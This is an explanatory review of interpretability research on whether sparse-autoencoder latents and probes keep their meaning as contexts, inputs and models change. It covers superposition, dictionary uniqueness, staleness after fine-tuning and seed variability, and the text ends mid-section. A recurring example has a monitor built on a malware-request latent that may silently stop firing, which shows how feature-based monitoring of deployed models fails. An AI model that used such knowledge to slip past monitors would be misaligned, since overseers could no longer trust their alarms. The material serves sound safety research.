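# Do interpretable features keep their meaning as contexts, inputs and models change?

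## What it means for a feature to stay the same

In interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally, a feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as French text or the city of Paris. Researchers find features with tools fitted to one model and one collection of inputs, then use those features elsewhere to explain a behaviour, edit it, or watch a deployed model for signs of trouble. These uses rely on the features keeping their meaning in the new setting. Whether they do depends partly on what "the same feature" means, and the literature uses the phrase in at least three ways.

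### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers per token, the token's activation. An image model does the same for each patch of a picture. In Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look at directions instead. On the linear representation hypothesis, an activation x is roughly a weighted sum:

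x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction for one concept, and the number a in front of it measures how strongly that concept is present. In this formula, the numbers vary from token to token but the directions stay fixed, which is the assumption in question here.

A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly tracks many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed with small artificial networks that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which the paper calls superposition. Because of this overlap, a readout along one direction also picks up part of whatever is active along overlapping directions.

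*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the smallest case of superposition, in which two concepts share a single number. One concept adds 1 when it is present and the other subtracts 1, so 0 should mean that neither is present. The scheme fails only when both occur together and cancel. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and a decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each concept. A purely linear decoder, with no cut-off at zero, never recovers more than half, however rare the concepts are. Three concepts can share a plane in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Any one of them alone can be recovered exactly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, which no decoder can distinguish from the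 absence of all three.

Readability therefore depends on which concepts occur together. A readout can become unreliable when new inputs combine concepts that were separate in the old inputs, even if the model and its directions are unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

In a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from a large sample of activations, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients f, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

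f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the coefficients to zero. Each coefficient belongs to one latent. Row i of E, with its offset, determines when latent i fires and how strongly. Column i of D, which usually has length one, is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of columns is the dictionary. Training makes the following loss small on average:

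L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, S is either the number of active latents or the sum of their coefficients, and λ sets the SAE's tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity.

The common designs differ in σ. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active latents and makes the penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent during training. The choice affects stability because a TopK latent can be set to zero on an input where other latents are larger, even if its own value before the cut is unchanged.

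*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) was for some time the largest open collection of SAEs, with more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models and over 30 million latents between them. It uses "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for the concept the model supposedly represents. The distinction matters because the SAE's loss doesn't refer to concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with coloured shapes. A small dictionary with three colour latents and three shape latents needs two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one with nine latents, one per combination, needs only one, so its sparsity penalty is smaller. The larger dictionary has no latent for "blue", although the underlying network is the same. The penalty also partly explains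 feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one, and feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

Linear probes are an alternative that uses labelled data. A researcher collects activations from, for example, French and non-French text and fits a weighted sum of their entries to separate the two groups. Because a probe starts from a named concept, researchers don't have to work out afterwards what it detects, but they can only probe for concepts that someone thought to label. A probe also shows only that the information can be read from the activations. Shi and colleagues cite a chess study in which probes scored 0.89 on castling rights in a network with random, untrained weights, because castling rights correlate with the move number. In their survey, they therefore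 distinguish three easily confused claims: that a decoder can read a concept, that a method has identified its direction, and that the model uses it.

### What can change

Several things can change after someone names a feature and before someone relies on it. The text can get longer. An activation late in a conversation carries information about much of what came before, and *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found in two language models that the intrinsic dimension of activations, a rough count of the independent quantities needed to describe them, rises steadily with position. Yet the SAE loss scores each token separately and by the same rule at every position. The kind of input can also change, such as from English to Korean or from chat to program code, which is called a distribution shift. The developer can change the model's weights by training it further. Someone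 can also refit the dictionary with a different random seed, size or dataset.

Each kind of change leaves different things fixed. While the model and the dictionary are both frozen, a latent's firing rule and direction stay the same, so longer texts or new inputs can change only what triggers it and what follows when it fires. Further training changes the model's activations but not the dictionary. Refitting the dictionary replaces the firing rules and directions while the model stays the same. If the model is updated and the dictionary refitted at the same time, either could explain any difference. A crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on several saved copies of a model, is one attempt to avoid that ambiguity.

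### Same direction, same inputs, same effect

Two latents, or one latent at two times, can match in direction, in the inputs that activate them, or in their effect on the output. An invented example shows how they can match in one of these ways but not in the others. Suppose a bank's customer-service model has a latent R that fires on 100 tokens of a test set, all mentions of refunds.

When the bank refits its dictionary, the closest counterpart of R has the same direction but fires on only 50 of those 100 tokens, because a new latent for "refund policy" covers the rest. Next, the bank updates the model and fits a dictionary to the new version. The refund latent there fires on all 100 tokens, but its direction is 60 degrees from R's, so an alarm that still reads the old direction gets half the signal. Finally, the bank removes R in two conversations without changing the model or the dictionary.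 R has the same direction and inputs in both, but removing it has opposite effects. In one conversation, the model was about to offer a refund form and now changes the subject. In the other, the model's instructions forbid discussing refunds, but without R it doesn't detect the topic and answers instead of declining.

A formula from Li (2026), *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ties direction and firing together. To ablate a latent is to subtract its contribution from the activations and let the later layers run on what remains. At the layer of the edit, the mismatch between ablating a latent and ablating its counterpart, as a fraction of the squared size of the original edit, is

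1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular), ρ measures how well the two firing patterns agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall firing strengths. A mismatch of 0 means the latents are interchangeable, and ablating nothing gives a mismatch of 1. For R and its refitted counterpart, c is 1, and ρ and r are both about 0.71 if the two latents fire equally strongly whenever they are active, so the mismatch is 0.5. The pair at 60 degrees, with identical firing, has a mismatch of 1, which is no better than ablating nothing.

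Li measured the mismatch at the output of two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and counted an ablation as carried over if the mismatch was at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Li also tested copies of each SAE with the encoder rows shuffled and the decoder directions unchanged. The decoder directions in every pair then had a cosine of exactly 1, but no pair passed.

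A single latent can affect the output differently in different contexts, even when the model is unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed latents of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. Few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. Latents involved in recalling which country a city belongs to more often had effects with some structure, though spread over several directions, while those involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, or in following a rule stated there, had mostly scattered effects. Scattered effects need not mean that a latent's role has changed, because a latent that helps to copy will promote a different word each time while doing the same job. Whether its effect counts as the same therefore depends on whether one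 compares outputs or operations.

What a latent detects and what it does can also differ from the start. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma 2. A latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it does nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 has a direction that promotes words for hair. It fires on other words, but amplifying it produces fluent sentences about hair. Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents per layer for both roles and found that latents rarely scored high on both. Monitoring a model depends mostly on whether what a latent detects stays stable, while editing behaviour depends on whether the latent's effect does, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

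### The usual measures

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between two decoder directions | When the latents fire |
| Firing overlap | Tokens on which both latents fire, divided by tokens on which at least one does | Direction and effect |
| L0 | Average number of latents active on one input | Which latents they are |
| Explained variance | 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations | Whether the rebuilt part matters to the model's behaviour |
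| Top-k probing | Accuracy of a labelled classifier that may use only k latents | Whether the model uses the concept |
| Ablation effect | Change in the output after subtracting one latent's contribution | Whether the effect is the same in other contexts |

Lieberum and colleagues also test the SAE's reconstructions by feeding them back into the model and measuring how much worse it predicts the next token. When Hoang and colleagues ablate a latent, they compare the reconstruction without it to the full reconstruction, because a comparison with the original activation would mix the latent's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error.

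L0, explained variance and top-k probing scores can all stay about the same while individual latents appear and disappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the smallest budget already came close to the largest in reconstruction and in probing with a single latent. But for one common SAE design, only 2% of latents at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million had a strict counterpart in the 500-million-token dictionary. A convincing verbal description of a latent doesn't guarantee that it is stable either. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with frozen random directions scored 0.87 on a test of such descriptions, compared with 0.90 for trained ones.

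Most comparisons of individual latents rely on cosine similarity, and most count two latents as the same feature if their similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Paulo and Belrose (2025) chose this threshold empirically in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on the small language model Pythia 160M from different random starting points, then paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. The cosines formed a high cluster and a low one. The two pairings mostly agreed in the high cluster, and where they disagreed the cosines were usually low. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In one of their example pairs, with a cosine of 0.97, the descriptions of both latents concern adverbs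 of frequency such as "often". In another, at 0.75, both concern percent signs. In a third, at 0.44, one latent responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. Paulo and Belrose chose the low pairs for contrast, so they don't show how often latents below the threshold differ this much.

Chance cannot explain a cosine of 0.7. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, and even the best match for a given direction among 131,000 random ones would reach only about 0.07. Real activations fill their space unevenly, so random directions are too lenient a baseline. A stricter baseline is to train SAEs on a model with random weights. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the share of latents that reappeared from run to run collapsed across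 a wide range of thresholds, while the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable set.

The exact threshold is still a convention. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 dictionaries but 0.4 for two from Gemma Scope, after an exploratory look at which latents added new information to a smaller dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowers the stable share for every type of SAE but doesn't change their order, so rankings are easier to compare across studies than percentages. A value of 0.7 also doesn't make two latents interchangeable. With c at 0.7 and perfect agreement in firing, Li's formula gives a mismatch of at least 0.51, twice the tolerance. Li also fitted a rule to predict from directions alone which ablations carry over, and it required a decoder cosine of 0.96.

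A monitor raises an alarm when chosen features or probes exceed a threshold, and its owner has to judge whether a feature has stayed the same without most of these comparisons. Suppose the owner picked a latent for requests to write malware, checked it on a month of ordinary chats and switched the monitor on. A year later the chats are longer, many are in languages the check didn't include, the developer has fine-tuned the model twice, and the alarm has been silent for weeks. Either nobody is asking for malware or the latent no longer fires when they do. The owner can use theory to predict which failures to expect, and retraining experiments to estimate how much the latent depended on a single training run. Tests against known labels reveal cases the latent misses. Measurements inside running models cover the longer chats and new languages, comparisons between checkpoints cover the fine-tuning,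 and trials of whole monitors come closest to showing whether the silence means that nobody is asking for malware.

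## What theory predicts about a fixed dictionary

The owner of the malware monitor relies on a dictionary fitted once, to one version of a model and one collection of text. Three mathematical results bear on what happens to that dictionary afterwards. Lubana and colleagues argue that the SAE loss contains assumptions about time that ordinary text violates, which would make latents less dependable as a text goes on. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They prove that under certain conditions only one efficient dictionary exists, and that SAEs recover more of it as they get larger. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, work out how much is lost by keeping an old dictionary after the model has changed. Each result idealizes language models differently, and much of the disagreement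 is about which idealization fits real models.

### Independence over time

Because the SAE loss scores each token separately, shuffling the activations of a thousand documents into random order would leave their total loss unchanged.

Lubana and colleagues draw out the consequence by treating the loss as Bayesian inference. One can read a loss as the negative logarithm of a probability, so that the coefficients with the smallest loss are the most probable ones. The reconstruction error then corresponds to the likelihood, which measures how well the coefficients f explain the activations. The sparsity penalty corresponds to the prior, the probability of those coefficients before anyone has looked at the activations. Penalties that add up over T tokens become probabilities that multiply:

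P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λS(f₁)) × … × exp(−λS(f_T))

A product of this form treats the concepts at each token as independent draws from a single distribution. It therefore assumes that the concepts at one token don't help predict those at the next, and that the number of concepts follows the same distribution at token 10 as at token 10,000. A paragraph written in French violates the first assumption, because French tokens tend to follow each other, and the rise in intrinsic dimension with position is evidence against the second.

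How strictly an SAE imposes the second assumption depends on its design. A TopK SAE uses exactly k latents on every token. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so it can use more latents on some tokens than on others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs don't limit the number of latents, but they apply the same sparsity penalty at every position.

A prior is also weaker than a constraint. If the activations of 100 French tokens all contain the direction for French, the reconstruction error alone is enough to turn the latent on at every one of them, and its firing will be correlated over time whatever the prior. The prior matters when the signal is weak, say at token 57, because the SAE doesn't use the fact that the latent fired on the 56 tokens before. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that this kind of unused information is useful. After a latent fires, the activations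 of the following tokens keep a component along its direction, so the latent can stop firing while its direction still carries a signal. This component fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Adding a contribution from latents that fired some tokens earlier improved the reconstruction, but not when the training activations were shuffled.

Other designs use different priors. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level information, such as a speaker's intent, is the same at every token of a sequence. This is reasonable for a short essay but doubtful for a conversation that changes subject. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a remainder, and assume independence only for the remainder. They acknowledge that this is still an assumption.

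### Support switching

The support of an input is the set of latents active on it. Lubana and colleagues prove that a tight sparsity limit forces the support to change between similar inputs. Suppose the activations near some point vary in m independent directions, and the SAE can use at most K latents at a time. If K is smaller than m and the SAE reconstructs these activations well, at least two of them must have different supports.

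To prove this by contradiction, suppose the same K latents were active throughout the neighbourhood. The decoder adds up multiples of K fixed directions, so its outputs would fill at most K dimensions. The activations fill m dimensions, which is more than K, so some of them would lie far from anything the decoder could produce. That contradicts the assumption of good reconstruction.

Suppose that similar chats with the bank's customer-service model vary only in how large the refund is and how angry the customer is. With K = 1, no single latent can represent both, so the dictionary needs separate latents for combinations such as angry customers with small claims and calm customers with large ones. Two almost identical chats on either side of a boundary between combinations will activate different latents. With K = 2, one latent for refund size and one for anger cover every case, so the active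 latents don't have to change.

The example also shows that the result holds only for K less than m, as the original paper's appendix states and proves, and not for K less than or equal to m, as its main text states. This matters for the comparison with Peng and colleagues, because K features whose strengths vary freely produce exactly K local dimensions. Support switching is therefore not inevitable in their model when the budget matches that number.

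An SAE that "reconstructs well" can also still make some error. If it tolerates an error of a certain size, it can keep one support across a patch of roughly that size, because everything in the patch is close to one point. The forced switches therefore occur between activations that differ by more than the tolerated error. The proposition also doesn't establish that real activations have more local dimensions than an SAE has active latents. It only implies that if the local dimension keeps rising along a text, a number of active latents that is enough early on may be too small later.

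A single concept can take up several dimensions. For example, the activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask when an SAE represents such a curve with a small fixed group of latents. They prove that an idealized decoder does so if the group spans the k-dimensional space containing the curve, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a circle in a plane, that limit is 1/3, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. Because the limit applies to every pair, the guarantee no longer holds if the dictionary contains even one pair of near-duplicates.

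When the conditions fail, the latents tile the curve, with each responding to one stretch of it. In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, Bhalla and colleagues found that a compact group of latents captured a shape best when about four latents were active per input. When fewer were active, unrelated groups of latents each covered a piece of the shape, and when more were active, many redundant latents fired at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, none of five SAE designs represented the tested concepts compactly. To represent calendar years, most of the designs learned some latents that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade. A monitor that tracks one latent from such a group detects only part of the concept, even when it is first installed.

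### When only one dictionary is possible

Peng and colleagues begin with a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the model has M features and every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of their directions with non-negative strengths. They also require that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. This makes the explanation of each activation unique, because if two different sets of K features produced the same vector, subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions that sums to zero. The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart satisfies the requirement for K = 1 but not for K = 2.

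This makes the coefficients unique when the dictionary is known. The uniqueness theorem for the dictionary itself assumes that the inputs are rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs, in proportions varied enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all. Any dictionary that describes all activations exactly then uses at least K latents on some input. If it has the same size and the same K as the original, it is the original dictionary in a different order. If it is smaller, it uses at least 2K latents on some input.

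The argument for dictionaries of equal size shows why sparsity can identify a direction when reconstruction can't. If two sets of K features share only one feature, say French, their activations fill two K-dimensional spaces that meet only along the line for French. A rival dictionary has to cover each space with K of its own directions. Its two groups of directions must therefore also share exactly one member, which must lie on that line. The direction for French can be identified this way because French appears with different features in each set.

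Peng and colleagues had the proofs checked by computer in Lean, so the open question is whether the premises hold. Richness is hard to satisfy. With 100,000 features there are about five billion pairs, and far more sets of 50 than any corpus could contain. Strictly speaking, no finite dataset is rich for K of two or more, since finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines.

Trained SAEs also differ from the dictionaries in the theorem. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that guarantees unique features for a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error. No SAE for a language model has zero error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is largely unknown whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet the conditions for uniqueness. Even with the correct dictionary, finding the right sparse coefficients is hard, and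 the usual encoder, one matrix followed by a cut-off, may be too simple for this.

### Which features a smaller dictionary recovers

The recovery theorem drops the demand for exactness. It covers a dictionary with m latents, fewer than the M features, whose error on the training text is within a constant factor of the best possible. Write pᵢ for the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) for the sum of these shares over all features beyond the m most common. The dictionary recovers feature i, in both direction and firing, if

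pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where the constant C depends on the accuracy required but not on m or M. A feature has to be common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out. If the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large guarantees only twice as many. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more than the theorem guarantees.

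It follows that a fixed dictionary's common latents should reappear in every larger dictionary, and that dictionaries fitted to different texts should share the features that are common in both. The next section covers Peng and colleagues' tests of both predictions. If the model's features are fixed, a change of text mostly creates gaps, because a feature that was rare in the old text and is common in the new one may have no latent. These gaps could still matter for a monitor. Requests to write malware, for example, are rare in ordinary chats, so a latent for them belongs to the part of the dictionary that the theorem doesn't cover.

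The theorem also assumes that the SAE's budget k equals the true K, which nobody knows for a language model, if it has one. If k is too small, the SAE can use fewer latents by merging features that often occur together, such as "pet" and "dog", into one direction. If k is 2K or more, the theorem no longer rules out a different, smaller dictionary. Between these extremes, k can differ somewhat from K. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations with exactly eight active features, using budgets from 1 to 32. With a budget of eight and one typical distribution of frequencies, about 94% to 96% of latents had a counterpart with similar firing in every larger dictionary. Budgets that were far too small especially reduced the agreement in firing, but directions often still matched.

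If two features always occur together in the training data, nothing in that data can separate them, whatever the dictionary's budget. Suppose every customer in the bank's training chats who asks for a refund is also complaining, that the two concepts have perpendicular directions, and that both always have strength 1. One latent pointing halfway between them, with a coefficient of 1.41, reconstructs every case perfectly. Later, some customers ask for refunds without complaining. The coefficient drops to 0.71, the reconstruction contains both concepts at strength 0.5, and an alarm with its threshold at 1 misses these requests. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that whenever one feature is active, each other feature is absent with at least some minimum probability.

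The one-sided case is more common: every labrador is a dog, but not every dog is a labrador. Here Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result. A large enough dictionary has latents that fire on the right inputs for both, but the direction of the narrower one is not unique. If a and b are the directions for "dog" and "labrador" and u and v their strengths, then for any positive number c

ua + vb = (u + cv)a + v(b − ca)

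Both sides give the same activation with the same two latents active, although the second direction has changed.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the opposite conclusion for SAEs that penalize the sum of the coefficients. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another one does, unless the two have the same direction. This is because merging such latents lowers the penalty. If "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions and strength 1, using a latent for each gives a penalty of 2, while a single latent along their sum gives 1.41. The result is feature absorption or feature splitting. With enough latents, this continues until every data point has its own latent, apart from points that lie on a common ray. A TopK SAE's loss doesn't reward such merging as long as the number of active latents stays within its limit, so the two theories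 can both be right about different losses.

Dorrell's condition can also test whether a dictionary still fits when the inputs change. For an SAE trained on GPT-2 small's activations on web text, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents and found no violations on the training text or on English Wikipedia. There were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on program code, with more on text further from the training data. One latent responds to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fires widely, including every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" does. Another represents islands and beaches in web text but fires inside nested indentation in code. Its meaning changes even though the latent and the model are both frozen, and the view that features are fixed and the dictionary has occasional gaps needs an extra step to explain this. Perhaps the dictionary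 has no latent for indentation, so indentation activates whichever latents have overlapping directions. Passing the test doesn't show that a dictionary is optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

### The cost of an old dictionary

So far the model has stayed the same. Gupte and colleagues ask what happens when it doesn't, and they simplify the SAE drastically to get an answer. Their linear autoencoder keeps k perpendicular directions and discards the rest, with no threshold and no sparsity penalty. Let h be an activation with its average subtracted, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and P the matrix that projects h onto the retained directions. The average squared error is the variance in the discarded directions:

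E‖h − Ph‖² = tr[(I − P)Σ]

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The best P keeps the k directions in which the activations vary most.

After an update the activations have a new covariance Σ. The old dictionary still projects with P_old, while a refitted one would use the best projection for the new activations, P_new. Subtracting the refitted dictionary's error from the old one's gives the staleness penalty:

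tr[(I − P_old)Σ] − tr[(I − P_new)Σ] = tr[(P_new − P_old)Σ]

It can't be negative, because P_new is the best choice for Σ. Its size depends on how far the old and new subspaces have turned away from each other. The principal angles θ₁, …, θₖ measure this, and for a single retained direction there is just one, the ordinary angle between the old direction and the new one. If λ₁ to λ_d are the new variances from largest to smallest, then

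(λₖ − λₖ₊₁) · Σᵢ sin²θᵢ ≤ staleness penalty ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d) · Σᵢ sin²θᵢ

where Σᵢ is a sum over the angles.

In a two-dimensional example, the activations have variances 4 and 1, and the dictionary retains one direction. Before the update, it keeps the direction with variance 4, and its error is 1. The update then rotates the activations by 30 degrees without changing the variances. The old direction now captures 4 cos² 30° + 1 sin² 30° = 3.25 of the total variance of 5, so the error rises to 1.75. A refitted dictionary would have an error of 1, so the penalty is 0.75. Both bounds also give (4 − 1) × 0.25 = 0.75, because they coincide in two dimensions. Small rotations add little error, with a 10-degree rotation adding only 0.09.

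A dictionary's error can increase without the dictionary being stale. If both variances grow by 1 and the directions stay the same, the error doubles from 1 to 2, which is worse than after the 30-degree turn, but a refitted dictionary would do no better. The owner therefore has to compare the old dictionary's error with that of a refitted one. Even if the difference is small, the best direction may have changed a lot. With variances of 4 and 3.9, a 30-degree turn adds only 0.025 to the error. Large turns are also likely in this case, because the smaller the gap between two variances, the further a given change in the covariance can turn the best direction.

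The simplification ignores an important property of real dictionaries, which have more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Those directions normally span the whole space, so no activation can fall outside their span. An SAE is instead limited by how many latents it can use at once, so a stale SAE may show extra active latents as well as extra error. Gupte and colleagues use the linear case to explain the mechanism. They do not claim that it predicts the size of the damage, which they measured on models trained repeatedly on their own output.

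### The same reconstruction from different latents

Their second argument concerns what happens inside the retained subspace. Let the columns of W be the k retained directions, so that P = WWᵀ and the coefficients are z = Wᵀh. Now rotate the directions among themselves, replacing W with WQ, where Q is a rotation. The new projection is

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

because QQᵀ cancels. Every reconstruction is the same as before, but the coefficients are now Qᵀz.

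Suppose z₁ carries the refund signal and z₂ carries something unrelated, such as the length of the customer's message. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new coefficients are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. A refund that used to add 1 to z₁ now adds 0.71 to the first new coefficient and subtracts 0.71 from the second. If both signals vary equally and independently, each new coefficient accounts for only half of the variance in the refund signal. A probe that reads both coefficients can recover z₁ exactly from their difference, but an alarm on either one alone responds to message length as much as to refunds.

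Gupte and colleagues use this to explain how refitting can restore reconstruction without making individual latents useful again. The same algebra applies when the dictionary stays fixed and the model changes. If further training rotates two concepts by 45 degrees within a plane where the activations vary equally in all directions, the covariance matrix doesn't change. The staleness penalty is then zero, even though each of the two latents now responds to a mixture of both concepts.

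The argument shows only that this can happen, and an SAE's sparsity penalty works against it. In the original dictionary, a refund with no second signal needs one latent with a coefficient of 1. After the rotation it needs two coefficients whose absolute values sum to 1.41, and one of them is negative, which standard SAEs don't allow. The penalty therefore keeps the directions from rotating when concepts often occur separately, which is roughly what Peng and colleagues assume, but it has little or no such effect when concepts nearly always occur together.

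### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Lubana and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both expect problems if the budget, k, is too small, but they differ on what raising it would do. If activations are sums of fixed features, raising k to the right level should give each feature one lasting latent, and raising it somewhat further should do little harm. If many concepts are curved, raising k should produce more and more redundant latents for each of them. The evidence is mixed. Bhalla and colleagues found redundancy in the token activations of Llama. Peng and colleagues recovered the curved arrangement of the 366 days of the year from twelve month-related latents, and argue that correlated firing can produce curves even if every feature has a single fixed direction. But they picked the latents by inspection and worked with embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole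 text.

For the same reason, their tests don't include token position, the point on which they disagree most with Lubana and colleagues. One could test this by fitting one dictionary to early tokens and another to late ones. According to the recovery theorem, the two dictionaries should share the features that occur often in both positions, even if each late token needs more latents. If few of the frequently active latents matched, that would be strong evidence against fixed features. If many matched and the number of active latents per token rose with position, Lubana and colleagues would be right that later tokens need more latents, and Peng and colleagues would be right that the features stay the same.

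Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that general latents that disappear in medium-sized dictionaries return in large ones, whereas Dorrell's predicts that they keep splitting. A fair test would train SAEs with a fixed budget and SAEs with a penalty on the coefficients, using the same dictionary sizes and the same activations for both.

After a model update, the owner can refit the dictionary and look for the old latent in the new one. The uniqueness theorem applies to each version of the model separately and allows the directions to differ between them. The possible outcomes point to different changes in the model:

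| Old dictionary's error compared with a refitted one | Counterpart of the old latent after refitting | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Same direction, same firing | At most a change in variance |
| Higher | New direction, same firing | The concept's direction has moved, at a cost in reconstruction |
| About the same | New direction, same firing | The concept's direction has moved, at no cost in reconstruction |
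| Either | None, but a probe on all latents still finds the concept | The information has spread over several latents |
| Either | None, and the probe fails too | The dictionary no longer represents the concept in a form a linear probe can read |

Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish the first row from the third, even though an alarm on the old latent still works in one case and may fail in the other. Telling the last two rows apart requires labelled examples of the concept.

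## Retraining the dictionary on an unchanged model

If the malware latent has no counterpart in a dictionary refitted after a model update, the update may not be the cause. SAE training starts from random weights, and the loss has many local optima, so a refitted dictionary can lack the latent even if the model hasn't changed. The owner therefore needs a baseline for how much two dictionaries trained on the same model differ. Several groups have measured this by freezing the model and changing only the dictionary's random seed, size or training data.

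### Different seeds and sizes

Paulo and Belrose trained their two SAEs for Pythia 160M on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents, compared with 30% of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off well above zero. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and larger values of k, and higher after longer training. Many of the unshared latents had accurate verbal descriptions, so a single run misses interpretable latents that another run finds.

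A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike than they should. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. This may explain some of the agreement that other researchers found between SAEs from different layers.

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They tried this on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these was a latent for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest neighbours had a cosine similarity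 of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on tokens where this latent fires, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error rose only half as much on those tokens.

Other latents in large dictionaries seemed to combine several latents of smaller ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary to break each direction into about four parts. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary about as large as the second SAE, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a final list of features and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

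### How often a latent reappears

Comparing two runs gives a yes or no for each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated a probability instead. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, a k of 64 and a billion training tokens. For each latent i of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. If that number is Xᵢ, the estimated reappearance probability is

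pᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

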